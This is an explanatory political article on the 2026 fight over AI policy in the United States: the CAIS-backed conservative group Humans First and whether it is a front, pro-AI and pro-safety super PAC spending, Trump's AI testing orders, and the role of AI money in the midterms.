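According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the idea for the group dates to 2025, when Joe Allen of *War Room* wanted to unite Bannon's listeners and disaffected liberals in one movement. Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, and says they began discussing the group that summer. He did not share the fear that AI would ruin humanity, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organisation in California in January 2026.

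Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan group. Amy Kremer led its conservative wing, and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led its progressive wing. That month about 75 people, from MAGA supporters to environmentalists, met in a Manhattan church to discuss the power of AI companies, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. At the time, the group was asking politicians to refuse money from the largest AI companies and their investors. One of its organisers told NBC that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and lent it money, and that the group would repay the loan from donations.

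The conservative and progressive wings separated in April. Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as its chair, and the progressives began to set up on their own. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said the partnership had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right work in completely different ways. Allen, who had wanted the group to stay nonpartisan, left.

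Kremer's loyalty to Trump is hard to doubt. She organised some of the first protests of the Tea Party, the conservative revolt against taxes and big government that began in 2009. She also helped to get the permit for the rally that preceded the Capitol riot on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. It is unclear whether the White House listens to her. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quotes an anonymous source who said that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all", but people close to the administration had a motive to belittle a group that was criticising its policy.

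On 18 July Humans First coordinated 142 protests against data centres in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). The number is better evidence of widespread local opposition to data centres than of the group's strength. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, residents were already fighting a data centre when they joined the day of protest. Few of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew much about Humans First beyond its name, and a local organiser learned only that day about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally.

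The group published a platform titled "America First AI Policy" in October. Gold reported that it called for stronger guardrails, export controls and visa restrictions. The visa restrictions seem much more typical of Bannon than of an AI safety group.

### Is the group a front?

The most widely read accusation came from the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier. Astroturf is a campaign that looks like a grassroots movement but depends on a wealthy interest. Schachtel argued that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, had built Humans First to win conservative support for a plan to censor AI. David Sacks shared the essay half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, and his post drew more than 21 million views.

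*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the America First advocacy group Bull Moose Project, describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic who have given away $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. It puts their political donations at more than $611 million, with 99.8% going to Democrats. The group also argues that the network hires a few Republicans in Washington to provide cover.

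More than 85% of the $43 billion is unspent. The donors on the list include Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who argues for developing AI quickly, so the political total is a poor measure of what AI safety campaigners spend. But the best-known effective altruist donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gives overwhelmingly to Democrats. Conservatives have a fair reason to ask who is paying for Humans First.

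The known link to Moskovitz is indirect. His foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024, according to Transformer. The Center's staff then founded Humans First, and the Center lent it money. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not funded the Center for several years, and that Humans First was already separate when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him", she said. That may be literally true, but the loan came from an organisation he had helped fund.

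Kremer later told Transformer that the group had not repaid the loan, and she declined to say how large it was. Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. This makes the reporting more credible on this point, because it embarrasses the funder's own side.)

There is less evidence that the Center or its donors control the group. The May letter asked for what many safety researchers want, but the bus tour and protests against data centres have little to do with extinction. Allen told NBC News that he had "not been head-hunted and stooged". Even Schachtel accepts that Bannon and Glenn Beck may have come to their doubts about AI honestly, and says the organisers "harvested" these views instead of creating them. If so, the donors paid to amplify opinions that conservatives already held, as most political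 donors do. Schachtel's charge of censorship also doesn't fit the May letter well, because the letter asked for tests of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not for control of speech.

Other conservatives objected to the group's allies. Schmad (2026) reported for Fox News that the group had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its July protests. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien accused it of posing as conservative. Chris Barron, the group's spokesman, replied that Trump had built his movement by turning other people into Republican voters. Spitfire News made the opposite accusation in March, that MAGA Republicans were quietly running a group that recruited New York leftists. The simplest explanation for both complaints is that the group included people from the left and the right, and each side noticed the people it disliked.

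Who funds a group matters more for some of its claims than for others. Humans First says that it speaks for ordinary conservatives, and its donor list is direct evidence on that claim, so it ought to publish one. Its donors are irrelevant to its claim that an untested model could help hackers shut down a power station, because engineers can test the model. A paid advocate may leave out awkward facts, which is a reason to check the argument rather than reject it. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, which examines such funding critically, quotes the view that there is "nothing inherently wrong" with a conservative organisation taking liberal money.

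Sacks went further in November 2025 and argued that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, Fortune reported. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of effective altruists. But voters worry more about jobs and children than about extinction. If the donors' money had created the distrust, voters would probably worry most about extinction, since that is the risk the money went to.

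### The other side's money

Leading the Future is the largest network of pro-AI super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, but they must name their donors and may not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Gage.

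Leading the Future would not count as conservative by the standard its allies apply to Humans First. Josh Vlasto, who used to work for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, runs it with Zac Moffatt, a co-founder of a Republican consultancy, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The group supports candidates from both parties, which displeased the White House.

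Some of Trump's allies hoped that another pro-AI group, Innovation Council, would solve that problem. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* points out that the group does not have to report its donors. Schachtel advises its action arm, so he is badly placed to complain about hidden money, though he may still be right about Humans First. Both sides also have links to January 6. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that the industry chose an operative with a link to that day to help elect MAGA candidates.

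Both sides also court influencers. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the big technology companies, accused Build American AI, Leading the Future's non-profit arm, of using outside firms to cultivate left-of-centre influencers without disclosing who paid for the advertisements. It cited a WIRED investigation of the non-profit. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that AI safety groups have also backed influencers' videos.

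In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. They included Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, Trump's former campaign manager. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) thought the similarities hinted at a coordinated but slapdash effort and asked whether somebody was paying for it.

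Similar wording is fairly good evidence that people worked from the same text, but it does not identify who wrote that text. It is also weak evidence of payment, because campaigns routinely send talking points to unpaid supporters. The posts are still suspicious, since populists such as Bannon and Hawley want to keep American chips away from China. But as with Humans First, proof that somebody paid the influencers would not make their position wrong. Selling chips to China might still be good policy, and critics would have to show why it isn't.

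Public First, the main network on the safety side, is less open about its donors than Leading the Future. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a non-profit that doesn't have to report them. It had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), including $20 million from Anthropic. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) noted that Anthropic was its only disclosed donor in April. Gage puts Anthropic's total at $40 million by November, which fits the earlier figure if the company gave again after June. Even then, tens of millions came from donors the public can't identify.

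The researcher Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Populists who think AI billionaires have too much power have reason to distrust both networks.

The Alliance for a Better Future launched in March 2026 to demand tougher AI rules, and its members include the Institute for Family Studies and the Heritage Foundation, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). It belongs to neither network. Littlejohn, in *Fighting for a Better Future*, traces it to a group chat of conservatives who fought the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and sums up their demand as "no preemption without protection". The group's origin and demand make it very hard to defend Gage's description of it as a pro-AI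 ally of Leading the Future.

The Alliance's funding raises the same questions. It planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026, and Littlejohn, who helped found it, does not say who is providing the money. Tim Estes of AngelQ, the children's AI company, helped design the Alliance. He could profit from rules that drive out less careful competitors, though he may also have started the company because he believes in such rules.

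### The order Trump dropped, then signed

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order on AI testing while technology executives were on their way to the White House to watch. The order would have let companies voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for it, according to Kahn.

Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had reportedly said that same week that he would not oppose the plan, but he then called Trump to object. Musk and Zuckerberg also called him. Kahn cites a Politico report that Sacks expected voluntary testing to work like a licensing system and feared that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. His fear was reasonable, because Humans First had asked for compulsory approval three days earlier.

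A few phone calls from rich men had influenced Trump more than a letter from dozens of his allies. The callers' success lasted 12 days, until Trump signed an order on 2 June that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The White House's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* page lists the order as "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security". The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) doubted that the review was voluntary, since the government could threaten to impose export controls immediately.

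The order was at best a partial win for Humans First, which had asked for mandatory approval. Officials had begun negotiating over an order weeks before the letter, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited its release. Pressure from the right may have made it harder for Trump to abandon the idea, but Mythos would have worried security officials anyway.

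### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The next day Bannon and Bernie Sanders appeared on the same stage at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington and demanded stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, so the AI safety community had again brought left and right together.

Curi reported that Sanders said regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". Sanders also called Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing". Such remarks can make these alliances difficult for conservatives. Bannon, for example, usually blames Trump's advisers and donors rather than Trump, which is harder to do alongside an ally who insults the president.

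Sanders and Bannon did not agree on a bill. Sanders promised one with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to ban the development of superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic rules. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration was meanwhile running a campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

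Trump's public statements soon changed. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

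Trump's tone changed more than his policy. He can accept guardrails while opposing robust regulation if the guardrails are voluntary, as they were in his June order. Conservative critics may have helped change his tone, but by then OpenAI had also disclosed a series of incidents involving its own systems, an election was approaching, and he was preparing to discuss AI with Xi Jinping. It isn't clear from his public statements which of these mattered most.

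### The midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn their spending into victories. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that some had already changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

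Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, counted $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs. Groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million and the industry's side spent $27.9 million, even though safety groups were "far behind industry fundraising" in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). One reason is that Leading the Future held money back and finished with more than $20 million in the bank.

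Other counts are slightly higher. Stan gives $79 million across 68 seats, a figure from White's tracker. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million and crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Gage's totals may change, because her figures stop at 6 November and the committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December.

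| Network | Who is behind it | Results that Gage lists |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won a Florida House race and safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and undisclosed donors | Four House Democrats won; four House Republicans lost; Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, won |
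| Alliance for a Better Future | Social conservative groups | Its Senate Republicans in Maine, Michigan and Iowa all lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed in the general election lost |

Gage's summary slightly overstates two results. She writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but she lists its win with Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, separately from its safe seats. Public First had backed his Republican opponent, so the industry's network won that contest. She also credits the last two groups in the table with defeating all 11 of their targets, but both opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so they had ten different targets between them.

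The industry's most expensive loss in a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican, though Gage found only $3.2 million of this in official filings. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have helped Andrews win, but Republicans lost Senate seats across the country that night.

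Win rates are a poor guide, because a super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White found that Fairshake, the main crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of twelve competitive races, based on a count made the morning after the vote. Most of that money came from crypto, though, so the count shows little about AI.

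Spending more did not win the largest primary fight either. In June the industry group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The Democratic wave makes it very hard to measure how AI money affected the November elections. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and more than 40 House seats, according to *5 hard truths for Republicans after a midterm massacre* (Averre, 2026). They won in Texas and South Carolina, which had been reliably Republican. Most Republicans in close races were likely to lose whoever paid for their advertisements. Republicans backed by either the industry network or the safety network lost, and Democrats backed by either won, so party predicted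 the result much better than the source of the AI money.

Gage concludes that the safety network's bet on Republicans "did not pay off this year". That is true if the network wanted Republican allies in the next Congress, but the losses don't show that voters disliked what those candidates said about AI. A fairer test would be whether they lost by less than Republicans in similar districts who received no AI money, and none of these tallies makes that comparison. Ricketts's victory isn't conclusive either, because crypto groups spent almost $13.5 million to defeat his opponent.

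Republican primaries would be a better test of conservative opinion, because voters there choose between Republicans. Public First's Republican arm spent heavily on House primaries in Texas, Axios reported, and two candidates it supported there, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer, were on the ballot in November. Their nominations suggest that Republican voters will still choose a candidate backed by AI safety money, though they don't show that anyone chose the two for their views on AI.

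An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. This is hard to reconcile with Blue Rose Research's finding in early 2026 that AI ranked low among voters' issues. Voters may have come to care much more by November, but people also tend to agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it. The figure also does not show which way AI influenced their votes.

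Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though most of the Republicans it backed had lost. Leading the Future said that 2028 would "show who actually cares".

Republican leaders mostly argued about other things. Trump denied that the vote was a referendum on him, and Vance blamed the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Why did Republicans lose the midterm elections?* (2026). Averre partly blamed Trump's choice of candidates and an unproductive Congress. Ten days after the vote, the party was still asking what had gone wrong, according to ABC News' *Republicans dazed by midterm election defeats grapple with what went wrong* (2026). Kremer wants Republicans to see AI as part of the explanation, but those who blame the war have little reason to change their position on AI.
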